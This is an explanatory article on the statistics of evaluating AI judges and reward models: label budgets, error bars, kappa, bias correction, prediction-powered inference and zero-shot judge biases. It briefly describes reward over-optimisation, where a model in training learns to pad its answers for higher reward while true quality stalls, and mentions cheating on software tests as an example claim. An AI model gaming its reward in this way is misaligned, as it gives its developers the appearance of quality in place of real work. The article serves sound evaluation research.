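# How many labelled examples AI judges and reward models need: zero-shot, few-shot and trained evaluators

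## What judges and reward models are, and what counts as a labelled example

An AI judge is a language model that scores a piece of text or picks the best of several. Companies and researchers use judges for work that people used to do, such as comparing two chatbots or choosing among draft answers. A reward model is a judge trained on records of human preferences so that its scores can be used to select outputs or train another model. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives the general form of judging as R = J(C1, …, Cn), where a judge J takes one or more candidate texts C and returns a result R, which may be a score for each text, a ranking or a selection.

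Reward models became important through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure that turned language models into chatbots such as ChatGPT. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes the steps. Developers collect pairwise preferences from many crowdworkers, train a reward model on the pooled preferences, and then use a reinforcement-learning algorithm to train the chatbot to produce text that the reward model scores highly. The crowdworkers take part only in the first step, and the reward model's scores then stand in for their judgements.

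Checking how well a judge or reward model evaluates answers requires human judgments, or labels, to compare it with. These are expensive because a qualified person has to read two answers carefully and record which is better. A project's label budget is the number of labels it can afford for all purposes, including testing.

### One pair, judged four ways

The usual unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in quantum physics. Response A explains in one sentence that the cat, shut in a box with a radioactive atom, illustrates superposition, because it is in a sense both alive and dead until someone looks. Response B repeats the sentence but replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", which is a different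 phenomenon, a link between the states of two particles. It also adds a clause about how paradoxical quantum mechanics is. The label marks A as better because B is wrong, although B is longer and sounds a little more learned.

A zero-shot judge gets instructions, the prompt and the two responses, but no labelled examples. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reprints a well-known set of instructions from MT-Bench, an early chatbot evaluation. They ask the model to act as an impartial judge, weigh qualities such as accuracy and depth, ignore the order and length of the responses, and end with a verdict in a fixed format. On the cat pair, the verdict depends on what the model already knows about physics and on whether B's extra length sways the model despite the instructions.

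Few-shot conditioning puts a small number of solved cases, called demonstrations, in front of the same question. They only add text to the input and don't change the judge's weights. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used three, five or seven demonstrations, each consisting of a prompt, two answers and the correct decision. A suitable demonstration for the cat pair comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023). The prompt asks for the surface area of a cube with side 4. One output is "96", the other explains the general formula without working out the answer, and the label marks "96" as better. A person would probably infer that a correct answer beats a long one that misses the point, but this single example fits the cruder rule "pick the shorter answer" equally well.

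A rubric states the rule explicitly, as written criteria for what the judge should reward, and may or may not derive from labelled examples. One rule in Zeng and colleagues' prompts is that an output should contain neither more nor less than the instruction asks for. Jayarao and colleagues' rubric for eloquent but mistaken answers ranks correctness above style and penalises invented facts. Either would count against B's padding, but a judge that lacks the physics will still be guessing, because neither includes the fact that the cat illustrates superposition.

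Unlike all of these, a trained reward model in its standard form takes the prompt and one response at a time and returns a single number, with no explanation. For the cat pair, a publicly available reward model called URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave A 4.48 and B 4.66, so it ranked the wrong answer first. Liu and colleagues also scored B without its extra clause, which got 4.47. Swapping in the wrong concept therefore lowered the score by 0.01 points, and the padding raised it by 0.19.

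Prompted judges and reward models now overlap. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) point out in *JudgeBench* that developers can also use a prompted judge's preferences in RLHF, which makes the judge a kind of generative reward model. Here, "judge" covers both, while "reward model" means only a judge trained on preference data.

### From comparisons to scores

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give each a mark out of ten, but a training algorithm needs a number. The bridge is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength p, greater than zero, and that the chance of a person preferring A to B is A's share of the total:

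P(A preferred to B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

Strengths must be positive, which is awkward for a neural network that can output any number. Writing each strength as p = e^r, where r is an unrestricted score, and dividing top and bottom by e^r(A) gives the form that reward models use:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A score gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Read this way, the cat scores have a gap of 4.48 − 4.66 = −0.18. That gives about a 46% chance that a person prefers the correct answer, which is close to even although the question has a plainly right answer.

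Only the difference between two scores matters, because adding 10 to every score changes no probability. A score of 4.66 therefore means nothing by itself, and scores from two different reward models are not comparable.

To train the model, a developer takes pairs with known labels and adjusts the weights to reduce the average of this loss (with natural logarithms):

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

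The loss is 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower. The cat pair would contribute 0.79. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap shows how strongly each pair affects the weights. Its size is one minus the probability the model already gives to the human's choice, which is 0.54 for the cat pair, 0.27 for a pair with a gap of 1 in the right direction, and 0.05 for a gap of 3. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin changes it very little, which is one reason the number of labels alone can be misleading.

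According to Lambert, developers usually build a reward model by attaching a small linear layer to an existing language model. This layer turns the language model's final internal state into one number.

The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that one number per response can represent what people want. *Lecture 8*, from the course that accompanies Lambert's book, lists the ways this assumption fails. Preferences drift while people are labelling, they depend on framing, and in complex cases they can be circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A, which no set of scores can reproduce.

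### What counts as one label

Labels differ in how much information they contain. A dataset of 36 comparisons may come from one person ranking nine responses to one prompt, because software can split a ranking into pairs. Four responses yield only 6 pairs. OpenAI collected data this way for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and Lambert reports that shuffling them into the training data as if they were independent made the reward model overfit. OpenAI fixed this by averaging them into one grouped update per prompt.

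Some labels record little more than the annotator's taste, so a judge can't learn from them why one response is better. Zeng and colleagues discarded one such pair from an existing dataset. The prompt asked for any yes-or-no question, and the annotator preferred a question about having lunch to one about attending a meeting.

Disagreement between human annotators limits what a judge can achieve. The standard measure is agreement, the share of cases in which the judge gives the same verdict as the human label. The human ceiling is how often one qualified person agrees with another person's labels on the same task. Zeng and colleagues cite agreement between annotators of 66% and 63% on two widely used datasets, where coin-flipping gives 50%. On their own pairs, which they had filtered so that one output was objectively better, expert annotators agreed 94% of the time. *RewardBench* (Lambert,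 Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the accuracy ceiling on some older preference test sets at 60 to 70% because annotators disagree. A judge with 68% agreement could be nearly as good as the labels allow or far below a competent person, depending on the human ceiling for that dataset.

### Three uses of a label

Developers can use labels to condition, train or test a judge. To condition it, they put labelled examples in its input as demonstrations, or include a rubric distilled from them. To train it, they use the labels to update its weights. To test it, they hold labels back and compare the finished judge's outputs with them.

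Prompting, training and testing all draw on the same supply of labels. A label in the prompt or the training set is no longer a fair test, since the judge could simply reproduce it. A milder version of the problem arises when a developer tries twenty prompts and keeps the one that scores best on the test labels. Those labels have then helped to build the judge, even though no model received them as input. Lambert suggests that readers training their own small reward models hold out 50 to 200 examples for testing. Someone with 100 labels who follows this advice has at most 50 left to build with.

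Researchers often avoid part of the cost by testing on public benchmarks, where someone else has paid for the labels. Four of them recur in this literature:

- RewardBench tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, in ordinary chat, trick questions, safety and reasoning.
- RewardBench 2 tests whether it can pick the one good response out of four, mostly on new prompts from real users, with a separate subset for questions that have several right answers.
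- RM-Bench tests whether it notices small errors of content, like the one in the cat pair, when the wrong answer is longer or better formatted.
- JudgeBench tests whether a judge can tell a correct answer from a subtly incorrect one on 350 hard problems in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

Some labels in these benchmarks come from programs or language models instead of human preferences. JudgeBench takes its labels from answer-checking programs, with a language model as a second check. For its factuality part, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used two language models to judge each response and kept the responses on which both models agreed, with human spot checks. High accuracy on that part therefore partly reflects agreement with other AI judges.

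*Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses one benchmark both to build a judge and to test it. It drops the subset with several right answers, which leaves 1,763 cases in five subsets. It uses 100 cases from each subset to develop the judge's written guidance and the other 1,263 to test the result. The judge's weights never change, but its guidance still draws on 500 labelled examples. The smallest subset has only 160 cases, which leaves 60 for testing.

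### Three meanings of "generalise"

A judge generalises if its verdicts still match people's on cases unlike the labelled examples. How demanding this standard is depends on how those cases differ from the examples.

The mildest kind is a new pair from the same source. In the cat example, this would be another factual question with answers from the same model and errors planted by the same method and checked by the same people. Randomly splitting the examples into one set for building the evaluator and another for testing it measures only how well it handles new pairs of this kind.

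A harder kind is a new task or a new group of annotators. For example, the responses might be legal summaries, or the labels might come from physics teachers who value vivid explanations more than the crowdworkers did. Tan and colleagues cite earlier research in which judges trained on preference data did well on benchmarks but often struggled with unfamiliar tasks.

In the third kind, the new outputs come from a process that optimises against the judge. A model in training produces answers, the judge scores them, and the model shifts towards whatever scores well. If the reward model in the cat example had supplied the scores, padding would have earned nearly twenty times as much reward as using the right concept. If this process goes far enough, it leads to over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Accuracy on fixed pairs is weak evidence here. *How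 to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models of the time, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues found that the best choice of reward model also depends on the model in training, because results can drop sharply when the two come from different model families.

### What "minimal supervision" leaves uncounted

Papers that advertise a judge built from few or no labels count only the labels collected for that judge. They leave out earlier training, which supplied most of what the judge learned from people.

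The largest uncounted source is the text on which the underlying language model first trained. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, measured how much of that text's influence survives. They trained reward models on two open models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, with identical preference data and settings, then had them score every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama versions leaned towards words of achievement and independence, and the Gemma versions towards words of love and friendship. The original models already showed the same split. More preference data narrowed the gap, but this took roughly 100,000 pairs, and with a third model family, Qwen, a gap remained even after that. These were small models giving one-word answers, so the exact figure may not carry over. Still,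 a few dozen comparisons will hardly remove the starting model's influence when tens of thousands leave some of it in place.

The second source is earlier preference data. Developers usually build judges on chat models, which have typically been trained with RLHF or a similar method. A "zero-shot" judge of this kind has been given no examples of the task at hand, but developers have already trained it on a large number of human comparisons of answers in general.

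Rubrics are the third, and the easiest to overlook because they look like instructions. Jayarao and colleagues curated a separate rubric for each of RewardBench's 23 subsets. The one for dangerous requests begins with the rule that the correct behaviour is to refuse. The chosen response in that subset is always a refusal, so the judge gets the rule behind all 100 labels but is still counted as using none. A developer with a new task would have to work out such a rule first, probably by looking at labelled cases.

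Pretraining and earlier preference data matter less when comparing two methods that start from the same model, because both methods share them. But if only one method is given a rubric, it uses extra human input that label counts don't include.

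## How many labels it takes to measure a judge

Without test labels, a developer can't tell whether demonstrations, a rubric or training have made a judge better or worse. It therefore makes sense to set aside the labels needed for testing first and use the rest to build the judge.

Labels used to build a judge can't test it fairly. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) applies this even to informal tinkering. Adjusting the prompt after reading the judge's mistakes on the test items is close to p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives the desired result.

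The split between demonstrations and test set should be by prompt, not by pair. Ranking four explanations of Schrödinger's cat, for example, yields six pairs. If the demonstrations show that A beats B and B beats C, a judge could infer that A beats C without assessing either explanation. Keeping all six pairs on the same side of the split prevents this. Within the test set, a judge that misunderstands one question will probably get several of its pairs wrong, so 300 pairs from 50 prompts carry less information than 300 pairs from 300 prompts. With a fixed number of test labels, labelling one pair from each of many prompts is usually better. The calculations below assume independent items sampled this way.

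### The error bar on one judge

If a judge agrees with a share p of n human labels, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 80% agreement, the margin of error is about ±11 points with 50 labels, ±5.5 with 200, ±4 with 400 and ±2.5 with 1,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels. A developer who measures 80% agreement on 50 labels knows only that the true figure is probably between about 69% and 91%, a range that includes both mediocre and excellent judges. Published benchmarks can have the same problem. TASTE (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) has 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, which leaves a margin of about ±10 points.

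The formula fails with small samples and extreme results. A judge that gets 30 out of 30 right would have a margin of zero, even though 30 labels can't show that it is never wrong. Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval, a standard alternative that works better in these cases. It gives 89% to 100% for 30 out of 30, and 67% to 89% for 40 out of 50.

Arawjo also measured what happens when a developer ignores the error bars. The task was sorting support tickets, with eight candidate prompts for a small model and 120 labelled tickets. In repeated draws of 20 tickets, the highest-scoring prompt was suboptimal 43% of the time. A prompt that got 13 of 20 right had an accuracy interval from 43% to 82%. Proper statistical comparisons ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of draws with 20 tickets, but in 97% with 80 tickets. The same arithmetic applies to choosing among judge prompts, although this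 task was classification.

### Comparing two judges

To compare two judges, a developer should run both on the same items. Only the items where one judge is right and the other is wrong help show which is better. McNemar's test, the standard paired test for yes-or-no outcomes, checks whether one judge is right on more of those items than chance would explain.

Say the judges differ in correctness on 15% of items and the new one is 3 points better overall. The new judge then wins on 9% of items and loses on 6%. With 200 items, that is 18 wins against 12, which could easily be chance. The number of items needed is approximately:

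n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / g²

Here d is the share of items on which the judges differ in correctness, and g is the gain. The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence and the 0.84 to 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it is real). With d = 0.15 and g = 0.03, n is about 1,300 items. Testing the judges on separate sets would take about 2,600 items per judge.

For judges that differ on 15% of items, test sets of various sizes allow the following:

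| Test labels | Margin at 80% agreement | Smallest gain detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±11 points | 15 points |
| 200 | ±5.5 points | 7.6 points |
| 400 | ±4 points | 5.4 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points | 3.4 points |
| 1,300 | ±2.2 points | 3 points |

With 50 labels, the new judge would have to be right in practically every disagreement to show a gain. Two versions of the same judge may differ on fewer items, so the test needs fewer labels. If they differ on 5% of items, detecting a 3-point gain takes about 430 labels.

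A small set of labels can therefore identify a bad judge but can't rank good ones. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, and the ten with the highest agreement on MT-Bench were within 2 points of one another. Public benchmarks don't settle the choice either, because their rankings can differ widely. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

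### Kappa and the problem of common labels

Raw agreement is misleading when one label is much more common than the other. BLiMP tests whether language models know grammar using pairs of sentences, about 5.5% of which are faulty. A validator that accepted every pair would therefore agree with the majority of human judges on about 95% of pairs. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), AI validators agreed with the majority on 94% to 95% of pairs but found only 9% to 20% of the faulty ones. A single person agreed with the majority on 87% of pairs but found 47% of the faulty ones.

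Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they really did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level. If people pass 90% of answers and a judge passes all of them, observed and chance agreement are both 90%, so kappa is 0.

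Kappa also changes with how common each label is, even when the judge's error rates stay the same. For example, a judge might pass 90% of the answers people pass (its sensitivity) and fail 70% of the answers people fail (its specificity). If people pass half the answers, the judge's agreement with them is 80% and its kappa is 0.60. If people pass 90% of the answers, agreement rises to 88% but kappa falls to 0.47. For this reason, *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) prefers Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 and equals 0.60 in both cases.

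Kappa can be negative even when raters agree on most items. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, reports a kappa of −0.11 on one rating scale, despite exact agreement of 78.6%. All the ratings were within one point of each other. Almost all were in one category, so the agreement expected by chance was about 81%, higher than the observed agreement. With only 28 rated items, a few disagreements were enough to make kappa negative.

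For preference pairs, the developer can fix this by shuffling the order of the responses so that the better one comes first half the time. Chance agreement is then 50% and kappa is twice the agreement minus 1, so an agreement of 80% always means a kappa of 0.60. This formula doesn't hold when the labels include ties. Norman and colleagues report 85% agreement for Gemini 3.1 Pro on MT-Bench but a kappa of only 0.51, while the formula gives 0.70. The gap is partly because their agreement figure leaves out the pairs that people called ties, while kappa includes them.

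### Measuring the human ceiling

Finding the human ceiling takes a second set of human labels. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people rated 300 answers from 0 to 100. Their ratings correlated at 0.967 on average, which is unusually high, while two small open models correlated with the average human rating at only 0.275 and 0.340. Label noise can't explain a gap that large. The models gave identical scores on three repeated runs for 97% and 92% of answers, so repeatability is weak evidence that a judge is right. Even with 300 answers, the 95% interval for the weaker model's correlation ran from 0.145 to 0.405.

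The human ceiling, the rate at which annotators agree with each other, is a benchmark that a judge can exceed. If two annotators are each right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 82% of items (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A flawless judge would agree with each of them 90% of the time. A judge that scores a little above the ceiling may be making fewer mistakes than a typical annotator, or it may have learned one annotator's habits.

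*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduced a formal test of whether a judge can replace a human annotator. The test needs the same people to label every item, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. It repeatedly samples items that have at least three human labels each, replaces one label per item with the judge's, and compares how well the labels agree before and after. By default, the judge passes if the data rule out an increase in disagreement of more than 10%.

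About 100 items are often enough for this test, which means at least 300 labels at three per item. Across 20 datasets, judges using the default prompt passed in 35% of judge–dataset combinations. They passed in 47% when each judge used its best prompt, but picking the best of several prompts gave each judge several chances to pass.

### Correcting a biased judge

Developers often want to know how good a system is, for example what share of a chatbot's answers people would accept. They can use a judge to score thousands of answers cheaply, then use a few human labels to correct the average score for the judge's bias. This correction does not fix errors in individual verdicts.

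The Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical screening, uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity. If the true pass rate is θ, the judge passes most of the good answers and wrongly passes some of the bad ones:

observed pass rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives:

θ = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge passes 60% of answers and has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the true pass rate is (0.60 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50, so the judge overstated it by 10 points. Dividing by 0.60, a quantity called Youden's J, also multiplies the sampling error by 1.67, so a margin of ±3 points on 1,000 judged answers becomes ±5. As J approaches zero, the corrected figure becomes useless.

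That calculation treats the judge's error rates as known, but people have to label answers to estimate them, which adds more error. With 100 good and 100 bad labelled answers, the margin in this example is about ±9 points, even if the judge scores an unlimited number of others. Having people label 200 random answers and counting the passes would give ±7 points. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out when the correction beats plain counting. A judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 85% on both, and at that level the correction does better only when the true pass rate is near 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two chatbots' answers, was accurate enough.

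### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference usually makes better use of the labels. It starts with the judge's average over the large unlabelled set and adds the average difference between human and judge scores on a small labelled sample:

estimate = judge average on unlabelled items + average of (human score − judge score) on labelled items

Suppose the judge passes 60% of 10,000 answers. On 100 others drawn at random from the same source, it passes 62 and people pass 52. The estimated human pass rate is 0.60 + (0.52 − 0.62) = 0.50. When the judge is usually right, the human and judge scores match on most answers, so the average difference between them is less noisy than the average human score. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge's scores less weight when they are less informative. With enough labels, its estimate is no worse than one from the human labels alone.

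The gain depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. Arawjo gives the number of purely human labels that would be equally precise, where n is the number of human labels and N is the total number of items:

effective labels = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

When yes-or-no labels are split evenly and the judge errs equally often in both directions, ρ is twice the agreement minus 1. At 80% agreement, ρ is 0.6 and ρ² is 0.36. With a very large number of judged items, 100 human labels are worth 100 / (1 − 0.36), or about 156. With only 1,000 items in total, they are worth 148. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) expresses the same relationship as a reduction of roughly ρ² in the number of labels needed, or 36% here.

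The more closely a judge's scores track human labels, the fewer human labels are needed. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) calculates that when the squared correlation between the two (ρ²) is 0.7 and the judge scores 2,000 items, 65 human labels give as precise an estimate as 200 would without the judge. Scoring more items with the same judge could reduce the requirement only to 60. However, on evenly split yes-or-no labels, a ρ² of 0.7 requires the judge to agree with human labels about 92% of the time, which is more often than humans agree with each other on many preference datasets. If the judge is less reliable on some kinds of item, labelling more of those saves up to another 13% in Kim's examples.

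A weak judge adds almost nothing to the human labels. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found only a marginal gain from PPI++ on a set of comparisons where the model's preferences correlated weakly with people's. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo suggests aiming for a squared correlation (ρ²) of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge below 0.2. On evenly split labels, these thresholds correspond to about 82% and 72% agreement. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human labels for each system being compared, and treats 15 as the absolute minimum.

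Judge scores need correction even when agreement is high. In one of Arawjo's simulations, with a kappa of 0.81, comparing two equally good systems on raw judge scores produced a false difference about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. If a judge favours long answers, the system that writes more gets an advantage on every item, and adding items only makes the wrong result look more certain. The bias can also hide a real improvement. In a synthetic example, a new version of a writing assistant was 1.5 points better out of 25 but wrote shorter text, and the judge's scores showed no difference. With 15 human labels per version, the corrected estimate was a gain of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

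### Reusing labels across models

Prediction-powered inference needs labelled answers from the system being measured. Rogan–Gladen can, in principle, reuse old ones. Lee and colleagues show that it stays accurate when the pass rate changes, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Someone who tests many models would then need to label far fewer answers.

Sharing labels across models can give badly wrong results when the judge's error rates differ between them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction with shared labels put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge's Youden's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers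 but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so one set of error rates couldn't describe both. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true lead. Checking whether labels can be shared therefore requires some labels from every model, which reduces the number of labels saved by sharing.

### The factor-of-two limit

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge's agreement with the true labels is at least 50% but no higher than the accuracy of the model it evaluates. Any such correction can then at most halve the number of human labels needed, however many items the judge scores.

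For example, if a model gets 90% of questions right and a judge agrees with human labels on 90% of its answers, the judge makes as many errors as the model. At best, the judge flags all the model's mistakes and an equal number of correct answers, so half its flags are false alarms. ρ² is then 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8 labels without the judge. The judge helps less if its errors are wrong answers that it fails to flag.

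The proof covers yes-or-no scores, randomly chosen labels and methods that are unbiased, meaning correct on average. It also assumes that judging is about as hard as doing the task. If the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four, so a judge can save more labels when answers are much easier to check than to produce. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and on MT-Bench, the gain with yes-or-no judge scores stayed below two, often well below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

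They also proved that high agreement does not guarantee that a judge will save any labels. Suppose people pass 90% of answers and a judge passes a random 90% without reading them. The two agree 82% of the time and have the same average pass rate, but the judge's verdicts contain no information about the answers, so they save no labels.

### Reporting the result

Readers therefore need more than agreement to assess a judge. The reporting checklists in Fiedler and Arawjo together call for the judge's exact version and prompt, how the labelled items were chosen, the number of labels, any correction applied, and confidence intervals. Fiedler adds sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J for each model, and Arawjo adds ρ² and the agreement between human raters. If these figures look bad, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than switching to whichever method gives the most favourable answer.

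## Judging with no labelled examples

Building a zero-shot judge takes no labelled examples, so a developer can use all the available labels to test it. Its score is also the baseline that demonstrations, a rubric or training would have to beat.

### Setting up the judge

The developer first has to state the question, and its wording can decide the result. In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a model on preference pairs from four fields, changing only the instructions about which field it was judging for. On academic pairs, the model picked the preferred response 77% of the time with instructions for academic work, but only 32% of the time, well below chance, with instructions for literature and art.

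The judge can then either compare two responses or score each one alone. Comparing every pair among ten responses takes 45 comparisons, while scoring them takes only ten calls, but single scores can be too coarse. On RM-Bench, a small Qwen model that Li and colleagues prompted to compare responses was right 61.4% of the time, against 44.2% when it scored them singly. The second result is probably below 50% because many pairs got equal scores, which counted as errors. Asking the model whether an answer is correct and using the probability of the word "Yes" as the score gives a finer measure. This method reached 64.6% on RM-Bench, but on a benchmark of individual users' tastes it reached 48%, against 57% for comparison, perhaps because correctness was the wrong thing to ask about.

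Judges often favour a response because of its position, so developers should run each comparison in both orders. If a judge gives response A an 80% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when it comes second, the developer can use the average, 60%. If the judge returns only verdicts, the developer can record a tie whenever the two conflict. This doubles the number of judgements, but position bias is common even in strong models. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of preferences about advertisements in chatbot answers, tested eight leading models. Swapping the responses changed the underlying verdict in 31% of cases on average, and in 24% for the most consistent model.

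Most of the eight judges leaned towards the second response, but Llama 4 Maverick leaned towards the first, so no single correction suits every judge. GPT-5.4 had no clear lean on overall preference but still changed 13% to 23% of those verdicts. Averaging removes a lean, but it can't determine which response is better when the judge has no preference between them.

The last choice is how to read the verdict. For a yes-or-no question, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, use the probabilities of the next word:

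score = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

This takes little computation and gives a graded score. Letting the judge write out its reasoning first takes more computation but usually works better. With reasoning switched on, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model that Jayarao and colleagues tested rose from 60% to 79% on RewardBench's trick questions and from 77% to 96% on its reasoning tasks, using 1.5 to 2.5 times the computation. Its score on ordinary chat rose only one point because it was already at 95%. Combining three verdicts without reasoning tripled the computation and added less than two points in any category.

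Reasoning also made the judge less sensitive to order, with 91% of verdicts staying the same after a swap, compared with 83% without reasoning. But the 0.6-billion-parameter version was too weak for the trick questions and scored below 50% on them with or without reasoning.

### Length and self-preference

Judging each pair in both orders doesn't reduce length bias, because the same response is longer either way. To measure this bias, Jayarao and colleagues took response pairs with checkable answers and had another model pad the worse response. On the trick questions, the 4-billion-parameter judge's consistency was only 59% without written reasoning and 72% with it.

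A preference for longer responses isn't always a mistake, though. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that longer responses tended to be preferred in one dataset, Nectar, and rejected in another, PPE Best-of-K. A blanket length penalty would help on PPE Best-of-K and hurt on Nectar, so deciding whether to apply one requires some labelled examples from the task.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text from its own model family. Swapping the order of the answers doesn't remove it either. Jayarao and colleagues told the judge that an answer came from "Qwen3", "ChatGPT" or a "Human Expert", and its consistency stayed above 90%. That tests the effect of naming a source, but a judge could favour a familiar style even when no source is named. Measuring self-preference properly requires human labels on answers from several model families, including the judge's own.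 A precaution that needs no labels is to pick a judge from a family that wrote none of the answers.

### How accurate zero-shot judges are

Two papers from 2023 made zero-shot judging credible. Zheng and colleagues, who introduced MT-Bench, reported that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. The second paper introduced G-Eval, a method in which GPT-4 writes evaluation steps from written criteria and then scores a text. The final score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by their token probabilities. These scores correlated with human ratings of summaries better than earlier automatic metrics did.

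Recent results depend heavily on the task. The small Qwen judge with reasoning averages about 90% across RewardBench's four categories. Cao and colleagues tested 21 judges, the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters, on pairs from 17 datasets whose reference labels came from people, other AI models or benchmark answers. Average agreement with those labels was 66.5%. Larger models did somewhat better; within the Qwen 3.5 family, agreement rose from 63.8% at 4 billion parameters to 70.8% at 27 billion.

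Cao and colleagues also studied why judges disagree. Besides an overall verdict, they asked each judge to compare the responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 86% of the attribute comparisons. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans, differing on whether specificity or insight should count for more. All 19 rated plan B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer rated plan A more insightful.

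That 86% slightly overstates the judges' performance because it excludes comparisons on which either judge changed its answer with the order of the responses. It also hides weaker performance on factual accuracy. When the judges chose different winners, they still agreed on which response was more harmful 91.5% of the time, but on which was more factually accurate only 64% of the time. This suggests that on matters of taste, a zero-shot judge often detects the relevant differences but doesn't weigh them as a particular group of people would, while on hard factual questions it may not detect the difference at all.

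### Why it works without examples

Language models learn from text full of reviews, corrections and arguments about whether an answer is good. To predict such text well, a model has to learn the common standards behind it. Instructions then only have to specify which of those standards to apply.

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) supports this with an experiment that put randomly labelled examples in the prompts of Llama models without chat training. This alone recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and the accuracy with many correctly labelled examples. Random labels carry no information about which answers are right, so the examples probably helped by showing the models what sort of question they faced and what form the answer should take. Chat models have mostly learned that already, so they should gain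 less from such examples.

### Inferring the labels from consistency

If the standard is already in the model, a developer might be able to extract a full set of training labels from it. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, do this with a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It looks for labels that make sense together, in that the model could predict each one from all the others. The score for a set of labels is:

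score = α × Σ log P(label of item i | item i, all other labelled items) − number of contradictions

The constant α sets the balance between the two parts. Wen and colleagues illustrate the idea with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. In each opposing pair, one claim must be true and the other false. The model's concept of harmlessness then favours labelling honesty and correct code as more harmless, because each of those labels makes the other more predictable. Without the penalty for contradictions, the search can end up giving every item the same label.

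Checking every possible set of labels would take too long, so ICM searches step by step. It starts with about eight random labels. At each step, it picks an item, gives it the label the model rates most probable given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. Early in the search, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it recover from a poor start.

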